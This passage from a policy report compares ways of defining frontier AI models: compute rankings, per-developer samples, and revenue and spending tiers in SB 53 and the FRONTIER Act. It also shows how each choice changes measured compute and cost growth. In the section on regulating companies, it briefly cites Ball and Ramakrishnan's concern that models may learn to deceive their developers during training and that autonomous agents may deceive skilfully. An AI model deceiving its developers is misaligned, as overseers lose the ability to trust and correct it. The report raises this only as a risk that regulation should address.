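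Using the top ten only partly protects against outliers. An extreme model lowers the rank of later models by at most one place, but it still enters the sample itself. Epoch AI found that two Go systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, could distort the growth trend on their own, and left them out of its preferred estimate of recent growth. Most of their compute had gone into simulating games to generate training data. Excluding them was reasonable, but it required the researchers to use their judgement after ranking the models.

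One way to avoid such exceptions is to rank only models of the same kind. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, tracks the top five language models. This is closer to the usual meaning of "frontier model", but it requires defining "language model", which gets harder as models begin to handle images, sound and video.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious complaint is that N is arbitrary. Epoch AI's database page used the top ten in September 2025 and now uses the top five.

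The choice of N makes little difference to research on growth trends. Epoch AI tried every value of N from 5 to 20 and got almost the same growth rate each time. Cottier and colleagues found similar growth in costs with N at 3, 5, 10 and 20, and chose 10 because it gave a large enough sample while staying close to the frontier. These checks don't establish whether a particular model belongs on the list. In the invented example, raising N from 3 to 4 adds F and J, while lowering it from 3 to 2 removes C and I.

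One developer can also fill several places in the ranking. If a single company had built D, E and G, it would have held all three top places from May 2023, and H would have missed the frontier because of one rival's models. This is a serious problem if the aim is to identify the leading companies or to make sure that each of them has duties, but it matters little to a researcher who wants to know how large the biggest training runs are.

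Epoch AI reduces the problem by limiting which models it records. When a model comes in several sizes or a developer saves several versions during training, Epoch prefers to include only the one that used the most compute. Other versions can still enter the database if they are notable in their own right, and a company can still release several separate large models. Counting only the largest model from each developer would be a more thorough fix. H would then rank third, behind G and B, and would qualify. But this rule partly ranks companies, and somebody has to decide which subsidiaries and joint projects count as one developer.

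Missing models are a more serious difficulty, because companies do not always disclose what they have trained. Epoch AI searched for every model trained with at least 1e25 FLOP and identified 33. Benchmark scores helped it find language models with undisclosed compute, but the leading image and video models had no standard benchmarks. For those, Epoch looked at the main services one by one and judged from users' preferences and the developers' computing resources whether a model might have used enough compute, so it could easily have missed some.

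If a large model is missing, the models below it rank one place too high, and one of them may wrongly qualify. If B were missing from the invented list, F would rank third and qualify. This error ends once G comes out, because the database then contains three models larger than B. In a field where compute grows quickly, most gaps stop mattering within a few years. That helps researchers who study long periods more than anyone who wants a correct list of the current frontier, where the gaps are newest.

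Errors in the estimates can also change the order. In May 2024, the two largest estimates in Epoch's data, for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, differed by only a factor of 2.5. That is less than the margin of error on even Epoch's most confident figures, so the order could well have been the reverse. The same uncertainty applies to tenth and eleventh place, where it could affect which model makes a top-ten list.

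Sevilla and colleagues allowed for such errors in their trends by multiplying each estimate by a random number between one half and two, and repeating the calculation 1,000 times. A researcher could do the same with a ranking and report how often each model made the top ten. A result such as "frontier in 70% of runs" would reflect the uncertainty in the evidence, but a law would still need to classify the model as frontier or not.

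The hardest objection to answer is that a developer can't know its model's rank in advance, so duties that apply during training can't depend on that rank. The rank can also fall between the end of training and release. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and came out seven months later. If the compute needed to make the top ten grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for its top five language models, it grows by a factor of about 2.6 in seven months. A model that would comfortably have made the top ten at the end of its training could miss it on the day of release.

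Because the bar never falls in a running ranking, a developer that knows the current bar can be sure that a model too small for today's top ten will still be too small at release. It can't be sure that a larger model will qualify, since the bar may rise. With a one-year window, the bar may also fall before release, so the developer can't be sure in either case. Ranking by release date also gives a developer near the cut-off a reason to wait until rivals have released larger models, which could free it from the duties without any change to its own model.

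Freezing the comparison for a set period would solve part of the problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* does this with three-month periods for a frontier-connected threshold, and a regulator could similarly publish the compute of the tenth-largest model every quarter. Developers could plan around that number until the next update, but the regulator would need a further rule for which number applies to a training project that spans two periods. Within each period, the ranking would work much like a fixed threshold.

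### Rankings in law

The compute rules in the European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois each use a fixed FLOP threshold, sometimes with other conditions, rather than ranking models. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, also used a fixed threshold. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the threshold was 1e26 FLOP for what the framework called controlled models.

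The EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities comes closest to a ranking, since it compares a model with "the most advanced" general-purpose models. Like a ranking, this test gets harder to meet as the leading models improve. A model that matched the best in 2024 and has not changed since may no longer match them.

The resemblance is limited because the Act compares what models can do, while the rankings described here compare how much compute was used to train them. The Act's definition also does not specify how many models count as the most advanced, or whether a new model has to match the best of them or only the weakest. A regulator that wanted to apply the definition as a ranking would have to settle both questions and choose which tests to rank models by.

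In practice, the Act's fixed threshold of 1e25 FLOP avoids most of these questions. But the definition is relative to the leading models, so as those models advance, the threshold covers more and more models that are well behind them.

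## Choosing by developer: leading models and large companies

A compute ranking can fill up with one company's models, and a fixed threshold ends up covering many models that are far behind the best. Choosing by developer avoids both problems by starting from a short list of companies. Researchers can sample one model from each company on the list. Legislators can use the list to decide which companies have legal duties, and those duties can cover everything a company does, including its work on models it never releases.

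### One leading model per developer

The table applies the developer-leader rule (one model per company per year) to the ten hypothetical models ranked earlier, assuming that three companies built them and that "leading" means the most training compute. Compute is in units of 1e24 FLOP.

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (built D, E and G) | D: 20 | G: 30 | none |
| Y (built B, F and I) | B: 5 | F: 3 | I: 10 |
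| Z (built A, C, H and J) | A: 2 | H: 4 | J: 8 |

X gets one place a year, so it can't fill the top three by itself as it could under the running rule. E drops out because X had released the larger D two months before, even though E was the second-largest model to date when it appeared. F, H and J, which the running rule left out, now qualify.

The sample also shows how the competition is going. Z doubles its compute every year, while Y slips back in 2023 and recovers in 2024. X's lead over its closest rival grows from 4 times to 7.5 times, and then X releases nothing. A ranking leaves out most of this because it drops companies as they fall behind.

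The growth and cost studies by Sevilla and colleagues, Lohn, and Cottier and colleagues did not choose their models this way. Epoch AI came closer in 2024 by measuring training compute growth separately within OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Sexton's Third Way list from May 2026 has one model per company, as the rule requires, but it covers only one point in time. Five of the companies are American, Mistral is French and DeepSeek is Chinese.

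Deciding who counts as a major developer is probably the hardest part. Including every company that has built a frontier model would be circular, because the rule is supposed to define a frontier model. Picking companies by judgement works for a snapshot but can distort a study of trends. Inflection, which had officially reported a model above the EU's threshold by June 2024, is not among Sexton's seven companies. A study that traced those seven back in time would leave out Inflection, which had been close to the frontier and then fell behind, so keeping up would look easier than it was.

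"Leading" can also mean either using the most compute or being the most capable. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, spends extra computation "thinking" before it answers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that o1 clearly beat other frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it was not the massive successor to GPT-4 that many people had expected. If a company releases a model like o1 and a larger but weaker one in the same year, the rule selects the larger model if it ranks them by compute and the o1-like model if it ranks them by capability.

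A capability version also has to specify what counts as a release. Sexton's entry for Anthropic is Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale. Anthropic had also built Claude Mythos, but gave access only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Sexton mentions these restrictions in the memo but doesn't explain why they should keep a model off a list of the most capable ones.

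Mergers can make a sample of leading developers inconsistent over time. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 but ran it separately from its own research group, Google Brain, until it merged the two in April 2023. In spring 2022, Google's own researchers presented PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, and DeepMind presented Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives about 2.5e24 FLOP for PaLM and 5.9e23 for Chinchilla. A 2022 sample includes both models if it counts laboratories, but only PaLM if it counts owners. Either convention is defensible, but a sample that counts laboratories loses Google's second, smaller entry after the merger, which raises the sample's average even if nobody trains a larger model.

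Choosing one model a year also leaves out models from companies that release several. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 at mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. A yearly sample would miss this evidence of how quickly abilities get cheaper, because OpenAI released stronger models later in 2025. Quarterly sampling would catch more of these models but would leave more blanks like X's in 2024. A yearly rule would also separate Mistral Large 3, which came out in December 2025, from the other six models on Sexton's list, which are all from 2026.

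### Regulating the company

Developer-based regulation selects companies by characteristics such as revenue or research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this entity-based regulation and argue that it should be the main approach for frontier AI, supplemented by rules about models and their uses.

Their central argument is that much of the risk does not come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a powerful algorithm, allowing a foreign government to steal it and build strong models of its own. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such failures. Rules about the properties of models do not address any of these problems.

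Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company whose best model is a skilled autonomous agent with no secret knowledge about biological weapons. The company also has a much weaker model that has this knowledge. Each might be tolerable alone, but somebody who combined them could do serious harm. Similarly, a company might run hundreds of small models in parallel on one task. A compute threshold applies to each model separately, so all of them may fall below it.

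Unreleased models are part of the same argument. A developer could use a powerful model internally, for example to trade on financial markets, without ever offering it to customers. Dangerous tendencies such as deceiving the developer may also emerge during training, long before any release. Duties that begin when a company puts a new model on sale come too late for these risks. (A model-based law can start earlier, and some do, but the legislature then has to write separate rules for training and internal use.)

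Ball and Ramakrishnan also want to avoid having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine their models and connect them to other software. If a law requires a disclosure for each new model, someone has to decide which of these changes create one. A company-wide duty could instead require regular reports on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies. In between, the company would also report major decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious added risk. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a regulator would still have to say which decisions are major.

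They compare AI companies with banks. American law regulates many financial firms according to features of the firm, such as its size, because financial products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates medicines one product at a time, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. The comparison with banks fits a model that runs on its developer's own servers better than one whose weights anyone can download. A developer has little control over a model after publishing its weights, so in that respect the model is more like a pill.

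Ball and Ramakrishnan offer a sample trigger clause that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must aim at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above a typical human level. They present the figure as an illustration and say a legislature could use spending on compute instead, or combine the two.

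A high spending threshold exempts small firms. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that a high compute threshold does too, but a fixed compute threshold becomes cheaper to reach as the price of computing falls. At the prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a run of 1e26 FLOP cost about $70 million. If the computing power that a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, the same run will cost about $19 million in 2028, and many more companies will be able to afford it. A $1 billion spending threshold will also become outdated, because companies near the frontier spend more each year, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need changing much less often than a threshold based on models.

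A spending threshold has another advantage over a trigger based on dangerous capabilities. If a company takes on legal duties when it finds that its model can do something dangerous, it has a reason not to test for it. Testing less wouldn't help a company stay under a spending threshold, except by the trivial amount it saves on tests.

Developers could cheat by splitting their spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking and labour law, and that such splitting would be easy to spot because there are so few frontier developers.

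### Revenue and spending tiers in legislation

*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a draft federal statute that selects companies by their spending and user numbers, with no compute threshold. A company would have to publish a safety and security framework once it and its affiliates had spent $1 billion on frontier AI research over the past 36 months. That is a much lower threshold than the one in the Carnegie paper, since an average of $333 million a year would be enough. If minors might use their products, developers with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States would have to publish a document describing how their models should behave.

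The laws and bills that have got further combine a company test with a compute test. Under California's SB 53, a company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a model above 1e26 FLOP. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the text that CounselStack reproduces. Utah's HB 286 had the same two tests and figures. It died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House told legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

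Revenue is easy to check but only loosely related to AI. The $500 million threshold counts all of a company's sales, so Google would meet it through advertising alone. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had nothing to sell yet would not meet it, however advanced its models were.

Federal legislators at first copied the revenue test. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a June 2026 discussion draft that put duties on companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would all have qualified. When the sponsors turned the safety part of the draft into a separate bill in July, they added a spending test. That bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has two upper tiers, and a company must meet both a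 revenue test and a spending test to enter either one.

| Rule | Model condition | Company condition |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie sample clause | None | More than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous calendar year, or planned for this one |
| Ball's draft statute | None | At least $1 billion on frontier research over 36 months |
| SB 53, large developer | Above 1e26 FLOP | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
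| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Above 1e26 FLOP | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Above 1e26 FLOP | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |

Companies recalculate the rolling 36-month period on the first day of each month. Suppose a young company has a model above 1e26 FLOP and has spent $200 million, $300 million and $600 million on AI in three successive years, with total revenue of $60 million. Its spending adds up to $1.1 billion, so the FRONTIER Act would treat it as a large developer. Ball's draft would also cover it if enough of the money went to frontier research. But its revenue is far too low for the upper tier of SB 53, and it has never spent $1 billion in a single year, so the Carnegie clause would cover it only if it planned to.

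The results are quite different for a laboratory that has spent $4 billion, spread evenly over the same three years, and sold nothing. Both purely developer-based triggers cover it, but the FRONTIER Act does not count it as large, because it fails the revenue test. This gap seems odd, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the bill's upper tiers as "keyed to" spending on AI development.

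The bill also defines that spending broadly, to include money for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI of any kind, whereas Ball's draft counts only spending that mainly serves frontier research. A company with one model just above 1e26 FLOP could therefore enter the upper tiers because of a large self-driving car programme. The broad definition saves accountants from deciding which research is "frontier". But it also means that spending on security and safety tests brings a company closer to heavier regulation, although for most companies these costs are probably too small a share of the total to matter.

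Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below, according to the Trahan summary. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and notify the government of critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, pay for an independent audit every year, and report catastrophic risks from their models, including those they use only internally. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether their precautions were adequate. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin argued that the tiers let smaller innovators spend their time on technology instead of paperwork.

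SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are therefore hybrids. A company's size determines how heavy its duties are, but it has none until it trains, or starts to train, a model above 1e26 FLOP. A company could spend $10 billion on many models that each stayed below that threshold and fall outside both. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such designs a reasonable intermediate step, although a hybrid still has the difficulties of counting compute.

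The FRONTIER Act also mixes company-wide duties with duties tied to particular models. The risk framework must cover internal governance, internal use and the protection of model weights, the company-wide matters that Ball and Ramakrishnan care about. But it applies to each of the developer's frontier models, so the weaker model with knowledge of biological weapons in their example could fall outside it. And because the first tier's reports depend on "substantial" modifications, the bill gives a Department of Commerce official 180 days to write criteria for what counts as substantial, a task that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid.

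The bill has not become law and may change considerably. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that in September the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. He thought the related AI bills might reach the floor as a single package in December. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections.

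On 19 November Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor, released an outline of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was still unpublished ten days later. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Any bill that Congress has not passed before its new members take their seats in January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced. The tiers in the table come from the July text.

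### Dangerous models from small firms

A small or thinly funded company might build a dangerous model while spending well below any threshold based on spending. At Heim and Koessler's price, a company could do one 1e26 FLOP run a year for three years for about $210 million. It could then spend almost $800 million more on staff and experiments before reaching $1 billion. Neither the Carnegie clause nor Ball's draft would require anything of it during that time.

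Hybrid definitions handle this case better. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same company would become a frontier developer as soon as it began its first training run above the compute threshold. It would have to publish information and report incidents, but it would be exempt from the risk framework and audit requirements. The Secretary of Commerce could also order it to stop developing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, because that power applies to frontier developers of any size.

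The hybrids also miss a cheaper model, V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek said the final training run cost about $5.6 million. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the run took roughly 3e24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the American threshold. The cost figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so a newcomer would need far more money. Still, DeepSeek soon built a reasoning model on V3, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count the company among those that reproduced the approach OpenAI used for o1.

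Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach might not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They argue that it would still be necessary, because the companies with the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own, such as more skilled deception by autonomous agents. This is a good reason to keep developer-based regulation, but it doesn't cover small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider separate rules for companies behind the frontier, which would work only while there were few such companies. They also mention strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models, but worry that these would restrict personal liberty. They most firmly support investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models. They admit that they have no very good answer to the wider problem of dangerous capabilities spreading.

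A better reply follows from their view that regulation's main task, for now, is to help the government and the public learn what the most advanced systems can do. If dangerous abilities appear first at the companies that spend the most, close scrutiny of those companies gives everyone else a warning before small firms catch up.

Two rates cited earlier give a rough estimate of how long the warning would last. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every nine months, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the cost of reaching that ability falls by a factor of about 3.5 a year. An ability that takes $1 billion of training compute today would take about $80 million in two years and $23 million in three. Both rates are uncertain, and distillation could shorten the delay, but two or three years is enough time to pass a law if legislators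 act on the warning.

The reply fails if a small firm discovers a dangerous ability before the large ones do. This was unlikely while progress came mainly from ever larger training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that scaling required so much compute and energy that regulators could see which companies were doing it, and argues that this period is ending. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves warn that automated research might find much more efficient designs. They use this as an argument against compute thresholds, but it also counts against spending thresholds. A threshold based on total spending is more robust because it still covers a company that moves its money from large training runs to other methods, but it misses a small firm that finds a cheap way to produce a dangerous ability.

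The FRONTIER Act leaves little room to respond if that happens. The Commerce Department would have to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, but it could only raise them. Extending the law to smaller companies or models would take another act of Congress.

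## How the rule changes measured growth in compute and cost

In 2024, Epoch AI applied three selection rules to the same database and got three different growth rates for training compute. The data ran from 2010 to May 2024.

| Selection rule | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x | 5.9 months |
| Running top ten | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x | 5.0 months |
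| Older rule (0.76 standard deviations above average) | 3.7x | 3.4x to 4.0x | 6.4 months |

Epoch published the growth rates and the intervals. The doubling times follow from them by arithmetic.

Epoch estimated each growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. A slope of 0.61 orders of magnitude a year, for example, means growth of 4.1x a year. Epoch calculated the intervals by repeating the fit on random resamples of the models, so they show how much the rate depends on which models were in the sample, but not how much it depends on the choice of rule. The intervals for the top ten and the older rule are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

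The gap compounds. If both start at the same level, compute that grows 5.3x a year will be 1.4 times as large as compute that grows 3.7x a year after one year, 2.9 times as large after three and 6 times as large after five.

Adjusting the settings within a rule affects measured growth much less than switching rules. As N went from 5 to 20 in Epoch's running top N, the estimated growth rate ranged only from 5.15x (at N = 11) to 5.44x (at N = 17). Each of the 16 confidence intervals contains all 16 central estimates. Sevilla and colleagues (2022) lowered the older rule's cut-off from 0.76 to 0.54 standard deviations, which added 12 models to a group of 20 but raised the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

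That study found that the compute of large-scale models doubled every 10.7 months from 2016 to 2022 (about 2.2x a year), while the compute of all models together doubled every 6.7 months (about 3.5x a year). The largest models therefore seemed to be growing more slowly than the field, whereas two years later the running top ten seemed to be growing faster. Between the two results, Epoch had changed the rule, moved the start of the period back to 2010 and tripled the number of compute estimates, so the reversal doesn't necessarily mean that the frontier had sped up dramatically.

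### Start dates and outliers

The 5.3x rate is an average over 14 years in which growth at the frontier slowed. When Epoch AI fitted a top-ten trend with one change in slope, the change came in early 2018, and growth after it was 4.2x a year (3.6x to 4.9x). The date is uncertain, with resampled estimates ranging from October 2016 to August 2019. A separate Epoch AI analysis of top-ten models released since 2018 also found 4.2x. Its result was similar for the top five or top fifteen, and for a start in 2017 or 2019.

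The first of these estimates leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the two Go systems that Epoch treated as outliers. Including both lowers the estimated growth after the bend to 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x), because two very large models near the start of the recent period flatten the trend that follows. If the line can jump to a new level as well as bend, the same set of models gives 4.4x, and that version fits slightly better by Epoch's own measure. Epoch summarised recent frontier growth as 4x a year and said it was not confident in its interpretation.

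The 3.3x figure now looks even weaker, because Epoch AI has changed its estimates for the Go systems. An analysis that Sevilla and colleagues cited put AlphaGo Zero at 2e23 FLOP, about two-thirds of GPT-3's compute. Epoch's later list of notable models up to September 2025 puts it at 6.5e20 FLOP, roughly 300 times less. Four earlier models on that list used more, so AlphaGo Zero would have entered fifth in a ranking of models released up to that point, and nobody would have needed to exclude it as an outlier.

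A rule that follows only the largest training run depends even more on a few such models. Lyzhov's *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) counted about ten doublings from 2015 to 2018 (about 10x a year) and less than one from 2018 to 2021 (less than 1.3x a year). Sevilla and colleagues found a much steadier trend among record-setters, but the two Go systems still affected it. Leaving them out raised the number of records between 2016 and 2022 from seven to nine, because several later systems no longer had to exceed the Go systems' compute to set a record.

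Earlier estimates of compute growth differed by far more than the estimates from Epoch's three rules do. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI reported, based on 15 systems, that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than 11x a year. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022, but got 3.7 months when they limited their data to roughly the period that Amodei and Hernandez had studied. Most of the difference therefore came from the dates. Sevilla and colleagues preferred a further explanation, that a separate group of large-scale models had split off in late 2015 and that a single trend line mixed the two groups.

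The slowdown appears under several different rules, though its size is much less certain than its existence. Lohn, who selected models by comparing them with the previous record holder, also found one. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* describes steep growth through most of the 2010s and slower growth at the start of the 2020s. Epoch found the slowdown using the running top N models for every N from 5 to 20.

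### Language models and individual companies

Training compute grew much faster for notable language models than for notable models in general. Epoch AI measured growth of 9.5x a year (7.4x to 12.2x) for notable language models from June 2017 to May 2024. The period begins when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design that language models now use. For the top ten language models since mid-2020, Epoch AI found growth of only 5.0x a year (3.1x to 7.3x).

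The start date explains this difference, not the ranking. Over the whole period from June 2017, the top ten language models grew 10.0x a year, slightly faster than notable language models. Language models began far behind the largest AI systems, which were mostly built for other tasks, and caught up around the time of GPT-3. After that, they could grow only as fast as the frontier.

Epoch also measured growth within three companies, using models that ranked in the top ten of the company's own releases:

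| Company | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | from August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |
| Google DeepMind | from July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x |
| Meta AI | from July 2015 | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x |

Unlike a developer-leader sample, these figures include several models per company each year. Their intervals overlap, so they don't show that Meta scaled up faster than the others. The figures also start in different years, and the average for a company that started from a low base includes more catch-up growth.

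Using only the best-known models makes the growth estimate much more uncertain. Epoch found growth of 10.9x a year for OpenAI's flagship GPT models, with an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x, because there were only five of them. Growth across the series was also uneven. By Epoch's later estimates, GPT-3 used about 160 times as much compute as GPT-2, which came out 15 months earlier. GPT-4 used 68 times as much as GPT-3 but took almost three years to arrive, which works out at 4.5x a year. A straight line through all five models averages the rapid early growth with a later pace that was quite ordinary. Epoch thought a line that slowed over time would fit better, and it considered OpenAI's whole set of models more representative.

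### Why selection changes the slope

Any growth rate measured this way combines growth in the field with changes in which models enter the sample. Three hypothetical cases with invented numbers separate the two. The results are arithmetic, not published findings, though some of the studies describe related effects.

In the first case, a researcher counts every model above 1e23 FLOP. The largest model grows 4x a year, and on a logarithmic scale the other models are spread evenly between the threshold and the largest. The average (taken on the log scale, as in Epoch's fits) is then halfway between the two:

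average log compute = (log of threshold + log of largest model) ÷ 2

| Year | Largest model (FLOP) | Average model above 1e23 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1e25 | 1e24 |
| 1 | 4e25 | 2e24 |
| 2 | 1.6e26 | 4e24 |
| 3 | 6.4e26 | 8e24 |

The average grows only 2x a year, because the threshold at the bottom of the range stays fixed. If small models outnumber large ones, the average grows more slowly. For example, it grows about 1.6x a year if it is a third of the way up the range instead of halfway. The models above a fixed threshold are therefore a poor sample for measuring how fast the frontier is moving, even when every compute figure is correct.

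A running top ten can err in the opposite direction and show growth where there is none. Suppose the field stops growing, and each new model's compute falls at random between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP, spread evenly on the log scale. The first ten models qualify automatically, and their average is about 1e23. After k models, the tenth-largest is on average this far up the range:

1 − 10 ÷ (k + 1)

After 100 models, a new model has to land in about the top tenth of the range to qualify. Those that qualify then average about 8e23 FLOP, eight times as much as the first ten. If developers release 20 models a year, this increase takes five years and looks like growth of 1.5x a year. The apparent growth then fades, because no model can exceed 1e24 FLOP and the average can rise by only another quarter.

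A similar effect may have raised Epoch's 5.3x figure. Its later list has only five notable models from 2010, with between 3.5e14 and 5.4e16 FLOP. Few older systems were that large, so most of the five probably made the running top ten. By 2023 the ranking was far more selective. This would make the early part of the trend line too low and the slope too steep, which fits the lower growth rate after 2018. However, the effect can't be very large. A top-five list becomes selective much sooner than a top-twenty list, yet Epoch got 5.3x from one and 5.4x from the other.

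Epoch's tentative explanation for the slowdown concerns hardware, not sampling. Before 2018, experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly once they saw that scaling worked. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to get.

A running ranking also hides declines. If every developer trained smaller models for two years, none of those models would qualify, so the list would have no entries for those years. A trend line through the remaining entries could still slope upwards.

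In the third case, the sample includes one model per developer. Two companies each start with a leading model trained with 1e25 FLOP. A year later, both have reached 4e25, and two new companies have entered with 1e24 each. Although the established companies quadrupled their compute, the average on a log scale falls from 1e25 to 6.3e24. An ordinary average roughly doubles, because the two large models dominate it.

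Following each company separately, as Epoch AI did, solves this problem but creates another. A newcomer that is catching up grows at a rate it can't sustain once it reaches the frontier, so averaging its rate with that of an established developer would not describe either company or the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's training compute grew from 2.9e24 FLOP for Grok-1 in November 2023 to 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 in July 2025, or about 21x a year. OpenAI took almost two years to go from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much compute, so its rate was about 3.2x a year.

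Missing data can act as an unintended selection rule. Epoch AI split the growth in training compute of top-ten models since 2018 into faster chips (1.4x a year), more chips (1.7x) and longer training (1.5x). Their product is less than 3.7x, well short of the 4.2x Epoch had measured directly. Epoch attributes the gap to different models lacking different figures, so that each trend comes from a different sample. When it kept only models with all three figures, the product was 4.3x.

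Sevilla and colleagues worried about a similar bias in the database as a whole. Adding little-cited papers evenly across all years would lower the trend line without changing its slope. But recent ones are easier to find than old ones, so a bigger database would probably contain more small models from recent years. They expected this to make growth before 2010 look slightly slower.

### Training cost

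Training costs have grown more slowly than compute, mainly because each dollar buys more computation every year. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of a training run as the value the chips and other hardware lost during the run, plus the cost of the energy used. They assumed hardware loses about 28% of its value a year. For models in the running top ten from October 2015 to the end of 2023, cost grew 2.4x a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. The current version of their paper includes 41 models instead of the original 45 and gives the same rate.

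Of the selection methods compared, only picking the models furthest above the compute trend line gave a noticeably flatter growth trend. Much as with the hypothetical fixed threshold, leaving out the small, cheap models at the start makes the trend start too high and rise less.

Leaving out models trained on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, raises growth to 3.0x a year (2.4x to 3.7x) and shrinks the sample from 41 models to 22. Most changes of rule had a smaller effect on growth. The researchers made this check because Google doesn't sell TPUs, so their estimates of what the chips cost were uncertain. But the check also removes most of Google's models, so some of the difference may come from leaving out a leading developer that gets its chips cheaply.

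The definition of cost has less effect on measured growth. Costs based on cloud rental prices grew 2.5x a year, although they were about twice as high on average. The price of buying all the hardware outright also grew 2.5x a year. The researchers reasoned that this figure should have been about 2x, because training runs were getting longer and a longer run needs less hardware for the same total compute. They attribute the discrepancy to the two estimates covering different models.

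Other cost estimates vary more widely. An interactive forecasting model from Epoch AI gives a range of 26% to 151% a year (1.3x to 2.5x) for growth in investment in large-scale training runs between 2015 and 2022. Epoch's November 2026 dashboard of current trends gives 3.5x a year for growth in training costs. Spending may well have accelerated, but these two figures alone can't prove it because they cover different periods and models.

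### Epoch's latest growth rates

On the same dashboard, Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x, based on the running top five. The trend has risen by a factor of about 10,000 over that time.

Epoch AI's latest fit for all notable models covers 428 models from 2010 to September 2025. The headline figure is 4.4x a year, but the table of results lists 4.7x (4.3x to 5.2x). The difference between these figures is almost as large as the 2024 gap between all notable models and the older rule. The interval in the table overlaps with the interval for the top five language models, so the choice between these two samples now makes little clear difference to measured growth, at least over the periods Epoch uses.

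A researcher can avoid selecting models by measuring a company's total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported that spending on compute was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. These rates are reassuringly close to those for individual models. But companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments, so total computing power could keep growing while the largest training run stayed the same size.

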